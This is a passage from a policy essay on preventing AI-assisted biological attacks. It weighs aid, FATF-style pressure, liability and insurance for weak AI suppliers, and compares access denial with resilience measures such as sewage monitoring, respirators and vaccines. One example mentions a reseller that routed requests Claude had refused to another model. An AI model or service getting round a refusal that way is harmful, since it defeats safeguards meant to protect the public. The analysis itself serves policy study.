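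An exchange of this kind answers most of Lewis's points. It does not require a crisis or a treaty, and it involves no formal promises that would need to be verified. But information alone may not change what companies and governments do. On Hirshleifer's island, it would be enough if the owners only doubted one another, but it would not help with an owner who would gain too little from a dike to build one. Refusals by hosted models seem closer to the first situation. No government wants terrorists to use its companies' models, and the improvement in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro between May and July shows that a developer can refuse a much larger share of dangerous requests with almost no effect on its other users. A Chinese developer that learned how to do this might well do it without any promise from Washington.

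Published weights are closer to the second situation. Chinese companies release their models openly so that people at home and abroad will build on them, and they would lose much of that advantage by stopping, whatever American companies did. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep restrictions on open models out of the talks, partly for this reason and partly because the American government also encourages such models. They would still let the experts work together on making open models safer, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem. Leaving restrictions out probably gives the talks their best chance of lasting, but it also means that the governments will not discuss a ban on publishing the most dangerous models, which is the only promise whose violation everybody would notice.

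## Raising the standards of the least protected countries and companies

When experts from two countries compare safeguards, they help only the countries and companies that would do more if they knew how. Others stay weak because they lack money, gain little from the protection, doubt that anyone else will act, or profit from being lax, and each of these causes needs a different remedy. For example, a DNA company that cannot afford screening still won't be able to pay for it if its rivals promise to screen. Nor will an offer of free software stop a reseller from accepting requests that other companies refuse, if that is how it makes its money.

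| Why a contributor stays weak | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot afford more | A small DNA company with thin profits | Aid, in money or in kind |
| It gains little from the good | The islander with a boat and land on a hill | A side payment |
| It doubts that others will act | The Texas students in large groups | Assurance, such as a published standard and mutual testing |
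| It profits from laxity | The reseller that sent requests Claude had refused to another model | Penalties, or loss of customers |

Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, sort campaigns against diseases in a similar way. If every country would eliminate a disease at home regardless of what the others did, no international policy is needed. If each would do so only once the others had, they need only assurance that the others will act. In the worst case, the last country with the disease would bear the whole cost of its own campaign but receive only a fraction of the benefit. Like the islander with the boat, it refuses to act unless the others pay, and each of them would rather someone else paid.

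### Paying the weakest contributor

Rich countries can have selfish reasons to pay for controls in poorer ones. In 1990 the economist Simon Vicary wrote that transfers for a weakest-link good may "involve no altruism on the part of donors". The following example is based on the two-country model in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007). A rich state has an income of 100 and a poor one has 20. Each divides its income between private spending and controls, and the lower of the two levels of controls protects both. Each state's satisfaction is its private spending multiplied by that lower level. Without a transfer, the poor state spends 10 on controls and the rich state matches it.

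| What the rich state does | Level of protection | Rich state's satisfaction | Poor state's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the poor state | 10 | 900 | 100 |
| Spends 20 more on its own controls | 10 | 700 | 100 |
| Gives the poor state 20 in money | 20 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Builds controls worth 25 in the poor state | 25 | 1,250 | 500 |

Extra controls at home only make the rich state worse off, while a gift of the same size to the poor state leaves the rich state a third better off than before, even though it must also raise its own controls to the new level. Help in kind works slightly better than money here because the poor state spends half of any money on other things. In this example, giving benefits the rich state only if its income is more than twice the poor state's.

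Theorists disagree about whether it is better to give money or help in kind. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) shows, according to Lei and colleagues, that money can leave both sides better off when the two countries are equally efficient at producing the good. A donor that can produce it much more cheaply has a reason to supply it directly. Lei and colleagues tested the question on 140 students in New Zealand, most of whom could give only money or only help in kind. The students played in pairs for 30 rounds, with incomes chosen so that the two forms should have worked equally well. But money produced more of the good when the incomes were 6.25 and 3.75, and help in kind produced more when they were 8.25 and 1.75. Rich players who could choose preferred to help in kind, even when that was not in their interest. The players could not attach conditions to their gifts,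 as a real donor can, which probably made money look worse than it is.

Help with AI safeguards is easy to give in kind, because a developer can copy a filter or a set of tests for another company at almost no cost. Free DNA screening software is the same kind of help. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) find in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* that lowering even one contributor's likely costs benefits all contributors.

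A donor will pay no more for others' protection than it would cost to protect itself. The nervous owner on Brooks's square island could protect himself with three sides of dike, so he would pay for at most three of the four sides of a dike around the whole island. Similarly, a rich state would pay less for other countries' controls if it could protect its own people from a pandemic cheaply.

### The reward for staying weak

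Aid that goes to the weakest gives contributors a reason to be weak, or to appear weak. In the example, a poor state that hid half its income of 20 would receive about 27 in money instead of 20. If it wasted that half instead of hiding it, the larger gift would make up two-thirds of the loss. Help in kind can also give a poor state a reason to stay poor. With an income of 22, it gets all its controls free and reaches a satisfaction of 550. With an income of 24, it would be rich enough for the donor to insist on sharing the cost, and its satisfaction would fall to 427.

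Companies could exploit such an offer more easily than countries, because they can weaken their safeguards within days. If a government paid for filters at whichever AI company had the worst ones, the second-worst would have a reason to weaken its own. A donor can reduce the problem by basing aid on a recipient's means, which are harder to manipulate than its safeguards, and by paying only after tests show an improvement. Large AI companies can afford filters, so there is little reason to pay them.

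### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the best-known case of richer countries helping weaker ones to supply a weakest-link good. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, most industrial countries had already eliminated the disease at home. They still had to vaccinate their people and inspect travellers, because an infected person could arrive from any country where the virus survived. They could stop only when every country was free of smallpox, so eliminating it in Somalia, where the last endemic case occurred in 1977, was as necessary as eliminating it in India.

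Some countries needed help for the reasons in the first table. India had wanted to eliminate smallpox since 1959, and Miller and colleagues attribute its early failure mainly to poor administration. *Towards the endgame and beyond* reports that smallpox was mild in Ethiopia and famine was a much bigger problem, so eradication was worth less to Ethiopia than to the donors.

The campaign cost $298 million, of which the infected countries paid about $200 million and international donors $98 million. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate that eradication saves $1.42 billion a year, enough to repay the cost in about eleven weeks. The United States alone saves about $150 million a year, mostly on vaccination. The Center for Global Development calculates that the United States recovers its whole contribution every 26 days.

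The smallpox eradication campaign nearly failed for lack of money. Barrett reports in *Global Disease Eradication* that its first budget passed by two votes, and that all the donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years. The United States could have paid the entire $98 million and recovered it within eight months, so in theory free riding should not have been a problem. Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that, contrary to the theory, success was not inevitable. Countries may therefore fail to fund the weakest contributor even when they clearly share an interest in doing so.

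The campaign to eradicate polio needed the cooperation of local leaders as well as money. In 2004 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused a vaccine that they claimed was tainted with the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. Polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it, after the world had spent 16 years and more than $3 billion on eradication. WHO eventually persuaded the leaders to rejoin the campaign. In the same year, doctors discovered polio in Sudan, where one type of the virus had circulated unnoticed for more than three years while official surveillance indicators looked satisfactory. A donor that pays for AI safeguards would likewise need to test them instead of relying on the recipient's reports.

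The argument for paying a country with little to gain also applies to AI, but the payments would not end. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox for good in 1980, whereas AI companies must maintain their safeguards and improve them as models become more capable.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Pressure can work where aid would only reward lax standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It cannot fine countries, but three times a year it publicly names those with serious weaknesses. Countries on its "grey list" have committed to an action plan with deadlines (FATF 2026). FATF calls on other governments to protect themselves against countries on its "black list", for example by ending their banks' relationships with North Korean banks.

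Most countries that FATF names eventually comply. By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and named 112, of which 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. In October 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and warned Vietnam about its slow progress, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by Finanssivalvonta, Finland's financial regulator. After these removals, 18 of the countries on FATF's June list (FATF, 2026) remained.

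Countries comply partly because being grey-listed is expensive. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) finds that much less capital flows into a country after it is listed. The law firm White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* puts the fall at 7.6% of GDP on average. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* finds a much smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Both estimates measure the pressure on a country, not whether terrorists find it harder to move money. Grey-listing also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, stresses that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers in grey-listed countries or disrupt humanitarian aid and the money migrants send home.

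Public listing has less effect on countries that are already isolated or refuse the terms. Iran has left most of its action plan undone since 2016, and both Iran and North Korea remain on the black list.

FATF first reviews countries with larger financial sectors (FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives $5 billion in assets as an example), because a weak law does more damage where more money flows. An AI equivalent could likewise begin with countries whose companies publish or host models above the capability threshold. But that means beginning with the United States and China, and neither would be easy to punish. FATF's grey list contains no country of comparable economic weight.

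FATF relies on banks to refuse payments. Cloud firms and websites that share models could similarly refuse access to AI, but they couldn't stop people who already have a copy. FATF is also slow compared with AI development. Under its newest evaluations, countries have three years to carry out the main recommendations, whereas open-weight models usually catch up with the best closed ones in less than a year.

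Negotiators may also choose a standard so easy that it changes nothing. Arce and Sandler cite a 1985 treaty that required European countries to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. On average, the countries had achieved two-thirds of that cut before the treaty was drafted. Negotiators would quickly agree on an AI standard that every large company already met, but it would not improve the weakest supplier's protections.

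### Countries that build no frontier models

Many poorer countries have no AI policy on biological weapons. NTI's *Risky Business*, written before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, examined 141 countries of the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. About 38 of them (27%) had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies addressed biosecurity. Neither the African Union's draft policy nor the guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations mentioned it.

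Few of the countries without a strategy have a company that could build a model above the capability threshold. Under the minimum rule, a country with no supplier cannot be the weakest one, so their lack of a strategy adds little to the danger from new models. A government without a strategy may still have the laws against biological weapons that Resolution 1540 requires.

In the least protected countries, a donor with a limited budget would probably achieve more by paying for DNA screening and training investigators than by helping a ministry write an AI strategy. Local companies can host open-weight models without safeguards or ship DNA orders without screening them. NTI warns that even small biological models can be dangerous, although most rules in richer countries exclude them. When a foreign AI company reports a suspect, somebody in the suspect's country has to investigate.

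### The fairness objection

Many people in poorer countries, and in China, see controls on AI as a way for a few countries to keep their lead. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Chinese and British researchers, criticises export controls and "technological blockades". It argues that they have not stopped AI from spreading and that such zero-sum thinking makes countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect most of the gains to go to rich countries and China. Companies there may replace call centres and other services in poorer countries with AI, removing the cheap-labour advantage on which those countries built their economies.

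The strongest form of the objection is that rich countries' companies created the danger and now keep the best models for customers they approve of, while poorer countries are expected to obey rules they did not write, pay for controls and wait for the medicines and jobs that others already have. Health campaigns offer some support for this complaint. Donors wanted to eradicate polio, though children in the poorest countries were more likely to die of measles. Miller and colleagues report that the polio campaign reached these children but in some countries did not give them measles vaccine at the same time, which would have saved far more lives.

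One reply is that poorer countries have more to lose from misuse. Their hospitals and laboratories would struggle most in a pandemic, and they receive about three-quarters of the estimated savings from smallpox eradication. Abungu and colleagues themselves want these countries to influence how companies develop advanced AI, partly because armed conflict and weak institutions leave their people more exposed to its harms. NTI encourages poorer countries to press for strict rules in the countries where companies build the models, as long as the rules do not hold back health care.

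Another reply is that few of AI's benefits depend on dangerous biological knowledge, so poorer countries would lose little from narrow controls. This answers the objection to refusals and filters, but not the objection to limits on chip exports, which slow all kinds of AI work.

The most practical way to raise standards is to share access in return for safeguards. Approved laboratories in poorer countries could use the restricted biology models at a reduced price if their governments required DNA screening and investigated reports of misuse. This would give countries with little to gain from the controls a reason to adopt them. The offer would have to reward countries for their efforts rather than for the danger they pose, or a country that had never hosted a careless company would receive nothing. Governments would also want protection against another cut-off like that of June 2026. A contract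 could promise notice or a substitute model, but an export order might override it.

Poorer countries also want a say in the rules. FATF, founded in 1989, launched a group in June 2026 through which the chairs of its regional bodies advise it, and Jamaica and Nigeria now attend its meetings as guests in their own right. An AI body that gave such countries a vote from the beginning could more easily ask them to comply.

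### Levers on companies

Governments are among the largest buyers of AI services, and they could refuse to buy from any company whose models fail an independent test. Such a rule, like the American policy on synthetic DNA, would not affect companies with only private customers, and the publisher of a free model may have no sales to lose.

Control of market access reaches further because it can apply to every sale in a country. A Chinese or French developer would have to meet the European standard to sell in Europe, and might find it cheaper to use the same safeguards everywhere. But it could also sell a version with weaker safeguards elsewhere. To prevent this, regulators would need to make access depend on how the company's models behave worldwide. Poorer countries with small markets have little such power unless they act together.

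Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even where no regulator has written a rule, but it works badly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of enabling a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100,000. A filter that cost $1 million a year and halved the risk would cut the expected harm by $50 million a year but save the company only $50,000, so the company would not buy it. Lawyers would also have to prove which model the attacker had used, which may be impossible if it was an open-weight model on a private computer. A fine for failing a safety test avoids both problems because it is imposed before any harm occurs.

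If the law required companies to buy insurance, insurers would have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more. That could work for fraud and ordinary cybercrime, where claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn which precautions help. But insurers have no record of claims from which to price the risk of a pandemic, and a single one could bankrupt them all.

American nuclear accident insurance offers a partial solution. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than this insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit set by law. A similar pool for AI would give careful companies a financial reason to inspect the weakest member and help it improve. However, the pool would cover only companies that a government could compel to join, which would leave out lax foreign suppliers.

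## Denying access compared with preparing for attacks

Aid, penalties and insurance can make some careless AI suppliers more careful, but a misuser needs only one supplier that remains careless. Governments could respond by tightening efforts to keep dangerous AI from likely misusers (denial), or by investing more in society's ability to detect, withstand and recover from an attack (resilience). The two policies compete for money and attention, and their supporters disagree about which should come first.

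### The case for denial

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for denying access. They argue that the threat of sabotage can restrain rival states, but that terrorists are too unpredictable for threats to work. Governments therefore have to limit terrorists' capabilities, as they already do by controlling uranium. Even rival states have a reason to cooperate on this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its weapons materials because unsecured uranium there endangered Americans too.

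Their strategy has three pillars.

| Pillar | Main measures | Route it would close |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | License sales of advanced chips, inspect data centres, and build chips that report their location and stop working if somebody moves them without permission | Smuggling chips to terrorists or small hostile states |
| Information security | Guard model weights against thieves and disloyal staff, and agree internationally not to publish the weights of expert-level virology models | Theft and publication of weights |
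| AI safeguards | Refusals, filters, customer vetting, compulsory government tests and liability | Misuse of hosted models |

Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose keeping model weights from the most capable states. They argue that doing so would take years and drive out Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. They think publishing dangerous weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival power, because terrorists can use published weights too.

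Some people would rather give everyone the technology and rely on defenders to keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this where defence has the advantage, as with a web browser whose maker can quickly send a fix to every user. But a power grid may run faulty software for years because it cannot shut down for repairs or the software's maker has gone out of business. Biology favours attackers even more, since a pathogen keeps copying itself while scientists look for a treatment.

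### Toner's objection

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that terrorists would attempt them and that one success could kill millions. But she thinks an indefinite effort to stop such AI from spreading would fail and damage freedom.

Her argument depends on the difference between frontier and fixed-capability policy targets. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the time. Training those models takes enormous data centres, so governments can find the few companies involved. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make a known pathogen. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive, but matching it gets cheaper every year. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem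 because terrorists only need a model that is good enough.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first governments would only have to watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that a task that needs a world-class data centre can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls on AI would likewise have to expand from data centres to home computers, becoming more intrusive and less effective.

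### How fast the cost falls

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of better chips and methods that underlie the dispute. Through the "access effect", a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, the cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Through the "performance effect", a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the most money also move ahead.

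A new supplier has to train a model, which takes less computing each year as methods improve. Most recent estimates of the rate are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three in which the computing needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, a roughly three- to fourfold fall each year. The highest estimate, a halving every two months, is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that sources differ by a factor of about ten. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of training further.

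Someone who has a model's published weights only has to run it, and running it is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the same range. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds a slower fall on a large online marketplace for AI models, about 70% a year after adjusting for quality. A task that costs $50,000 now would cost $500 in two years at Epoch AI's fastest rate and $4,500 at the marketplace rate. Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models tend to do better on tests than in real work, so the true fall may be slower.

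If all developers can use the same methods, the time a poorer developer needs to catch up with a richer one's present model is

lag in years = log(richer budget ÷ poorer budget) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Lag with a tenth of the leader's budget | Lag with a hundredth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
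| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

The lag behind the leaders does not shrink over time, because they also benefit from every improvement. They lengthen it by increasing their budgets and keeping some methods secret. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who can run the model gains its capabilities at once, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about three to ten months.

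The weakest link gets weaker as the number of suppliers grows, even if no company's standards slip, because a misuser has more companies to choose from. Suppose three companies can afford to train a dangerous model today, and that the number triples whenever the cost falls tenfold, which takes about two years if efficiency triples each year. If each company has an independent 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 27% now, 61% in two years and 94% in four.

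The performance effect gives defenders an opportunity. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to reach dangerous abilities first, so those developers can warn governments and use their better models to build defences. This works well for software, where a stronger model can find a flaw before attackers exploit it with weaker ones. It may fail in biology, because even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. Defenders also lose their advantage if performance on a task has a ceiling, because once a model can correct every mistake in an attacker's plan, a better model elsewhere does not make that plan less dangerous.

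### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping power and water operators improve their security, and building new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, better disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

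Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how long the defences take to build:

time exposed = time to build the defence − warning before the capability appears − delay before it spreads.

If a defence takes four years to put in place, one year's warning and a six-month delay from denying access still leave people exposed for two and a half years. Denying access for another six months would cut that to two years, as would starting work on the defence six months earlier. Four years is realistic for some measures. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the hardest of the nine defences that RAND proposed in August would take longer.

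The short lag between frontier and open-weight models makes lasting denial less plausible, as Toner argues, but it also leaves less time for her strategy. She describes a lag of "months or years", and it is now months. Better forecasts would let governments start preparing earlier. She judged that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's 2025 statement that its models were close to giving meaningful help. The laboratory trial that year found no clear benefit to novices, so governments may have had more time than she feared.

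A buffer also helps only if people use it. The restricted release of Mythos gave software defenders a head start, but maintainers have so far fixed few of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* concludes from that release that governments are underprepared, and urges them to build biosecurity infrastructure before AI makes a similar jump in biology. Unlike software fixes, most biological defences require factories, buildings and trained staff.

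### Defences against an outbreak

Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, a warning issued 20 days earlier reaches doctors when there are a thirty-second as many cases. Harvard's Belfer Center considers current detection too reactive because health systems often notice a disease only after it has begun to spread. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, recommend a permanent American network that tests sewage and sequences all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. They also propose a trust fund that releases emergency money automatically, so the response does not have to wait for Congress.

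Masks and clean air work against many airborne pathogens, including unknown ones, so people can prepare before they know which pathogen they will face. Mask stocks have been far too small. In March 2020 the US government held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators would reduce the number needed. Building managers can clean indoor air with better ventilation, filters or ultraviolet lamps, which some hospitals have long used against tuberculosis.

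Vaccines take longer because scientists must first identify the pathogen. Regulators authorised the first well-tested COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut this to 100 days. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion on pandemic defences over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion on vaccines, but Congress funded little of it. In 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, one of the fastest kinds to design.

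The next table gives rough costs. Those for masks and air filters are illustrations based on typical prices.

| Defence | How contributions combine | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Weaker-link, since an outbreak can grow unnoticed in the least-monitored places | Sewage tests for known viruses are common in rich countries; sequencing for unknown ones is mostly at the pilot stage | About $125 million a year for the American sewage programme in 2025 |
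| Respirators | Mostly private, since each protects its wearer whatever others do | Available, but stocks are small | $1.5 billion for 50 million essential workers at $30 each |
| Cleaner indoor air | Roughly a sum, building by building | Filters are available; few buildings have enough | $600 million for three million classrooms at $200 each, plus running costs |
| Vaccines | Best-shot for the design, closer to a sum for manufacture and delivery | Months for a new disease | $24.2 billion in the 2021 plan |

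The second column shows an advantage of resilience over denial. A strict country cannot protect itself from a careless foreign AI company by improving its own AI safeguards, but it can buy respirators and filters without anyone's cooperation, just as Brooks's nervous landowner could build a dike around his own land. Detection depends more on other countries. Sewage tests at an airport can reveal an outbreak in a country with no monitoring, but only after infected travellers arrive, so rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for monitoring elsewhere.

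### The limits of resilience

Each of these defences is weak alone. Suppose ten people catch a new virus and cases double every four days. If nothing slowed the outbreak, it would reach about 335 million people in 100 days, before even CEPI's fast vaccine was ready. If masks, clean air and other precautions lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, it would reach only 320 people in the same period. Whether the vaccine arrives in time therefore depends on the cheap physical defences, which need to be in place when the outbreak starts.

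People will still die before the response takes effect. About 1.5 million people had been reported dead from COVID-19 when the first vaccines won approval in December 2020. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, even though the best-shot part of the problem, developing a working vaccine, had been solved. ScholarPeer explains that RAND's plan concerns events at least ten times as large as that pandemic, so it concentrates on preventing a release rather than coping with one.

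Attackers may also improve faster than defenders. The biosecurity writers Scharfman and Strahle point out in *Biosecurity Strategy* (2026) that physical defences do not improve as fast as computing, whereas AI help with laboratory work might. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports a RAND team's view that biology currently favours attackers. Defenders' one clear advantage is having more money, better laboratories and the freedom to work openly, but cheaper biotechnology could erode it. AI can also help defenders. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to its technology priorities and called for its use in disease surveillance, diagnosis and drug development.

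Governments also tend to neglect defences between emergencies. Masks expire, and it is hard to justify spending on an outbreak that has not happened. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the sewage programme by about four-fifths. Toner concedes that if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years, her strategy may not prevent a catastrophe.

### What strict denial would cost

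The controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose apply to high-end chips, so most people would hardly notice them at first. They would threaten liberty later if governments tried to keep them effective as dangerous models needed fewer chips. Toner points out that export controls can limit who builds an enormous data centre but cannot stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement. To find that person, the authorities would have to monitor ordinary computers or their owners. Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world describes an extreme version of this monitoring, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers check the video and audio for signs of dangerous activity.

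Denial also gives power to whoever controls access. One proposal would make chips stop working unless they regularly received permission from an authority, which could then withhold permission from a political opponent or a foreign country. Lawfare reports that in 2026 the US government cut off access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. A government may need such powers in an emergency, but unless it publishes its criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it is using them well. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a state with a monopoly on the most powerful AI could use it for surveillance and become impossible to remove.

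Restricting access also gives companies more power. NTI warns that closed biological datasets could leave the most powerful abilities with a few rich companies. In its spring 2026 survey, NTI adds that restricted access may prevent some misuse but also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the models can do. That would weaken Toner's strategy, which depends on accurate forecasts.

The harm to medicine is harder to see because nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed treatment would have saved. Suppose strict controls delay a set of treatments by one month, and those treatments would save 120,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to 10,000 deaths. The controls would save as many lives on average if they lowered the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in 1,000. Narrow controls on a few dangerous subjects could plausibly save at least as many lives as they lose,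 because they delay little research. Broad limits on biological data or AI models would have to prevent many more deaths to make up for the research they delay. RAND proposes a narrow control, which would give only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most useful for weapons. According to Owens, openly available data is the greater concern, because companies already restrict access to much of theirs.

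### Where the two sides agree

Toner, like Hendrycks and colleagues, wants to delay the spread of dangerous AI and use the time to prepare. She reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but their paper says that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports "limited, targeted" efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous capability, including delays before developers publish comparable open models.

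Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures for denial in detail and give resilience a few sentences, while Toner would put most of the effort into resilience. Since capabilities spread soon after they first appear and some defences take years to build, her priority seems right for any capability that is about to spread. But denial is most useful just after a capability appears, when only one or two companies have it and delaying its spread requires little surveillance. Neither side's argument justifies waiting to build defences until denial has failed.

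### Lone attackers and state programmes

The best mix also depends on the attacker. RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly equipped individual to a state whose science nearly matches America's. According to ScholarPeer, RAND found that the attackers who are easiest to block are often the hardest to deter. A person with little training may give up without AI advice or a supplier of materials, but may not fear prison or death if driven by ideology. A state has its own scientists, laboratories and perhaps AI models, so foreign companies cannot deny it much, but the threat of losing its cities, trade or government may deter it.

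According to CNAS (2024), an American think tank, states hold back from large biological attacks because the weapons are imprecise and unwieldy, while terrorists have mostly failed because the weapons are hard to make. AI advice does more to solve the terrorists' problem than the states' problem.

Deterring a state from a biological attack requires investigators to be able to identify the attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to build the capacity to tell quickly whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and to detect signs of genetic engineering. A state that expects to be caught has more reason to fear retaliation. This capacity also makes a country less likely to retaliate against an innocent state after a terrorist attack or a natural outbreak.

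Preparedness can also deter attackers by making success less likely. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for a layered defence before AI-enabled weapons have been shown to work. A state that wants a military advantage has little reason to release a virus that its enemy can contain within weeks. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may try anyway, but would kill fewer.

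A rich group with no territory, like Aum Shinrikyo, may be the hardest attacker to stop. It can hire scientists and run its own models, and there is no country to retaliate against. The police may discover it in time, especially if AI companies and DNA suppliers share warnings. If the police do not, the number of deaths will depend on the monitoring, masks and vaccines that governments paid for beforehand.
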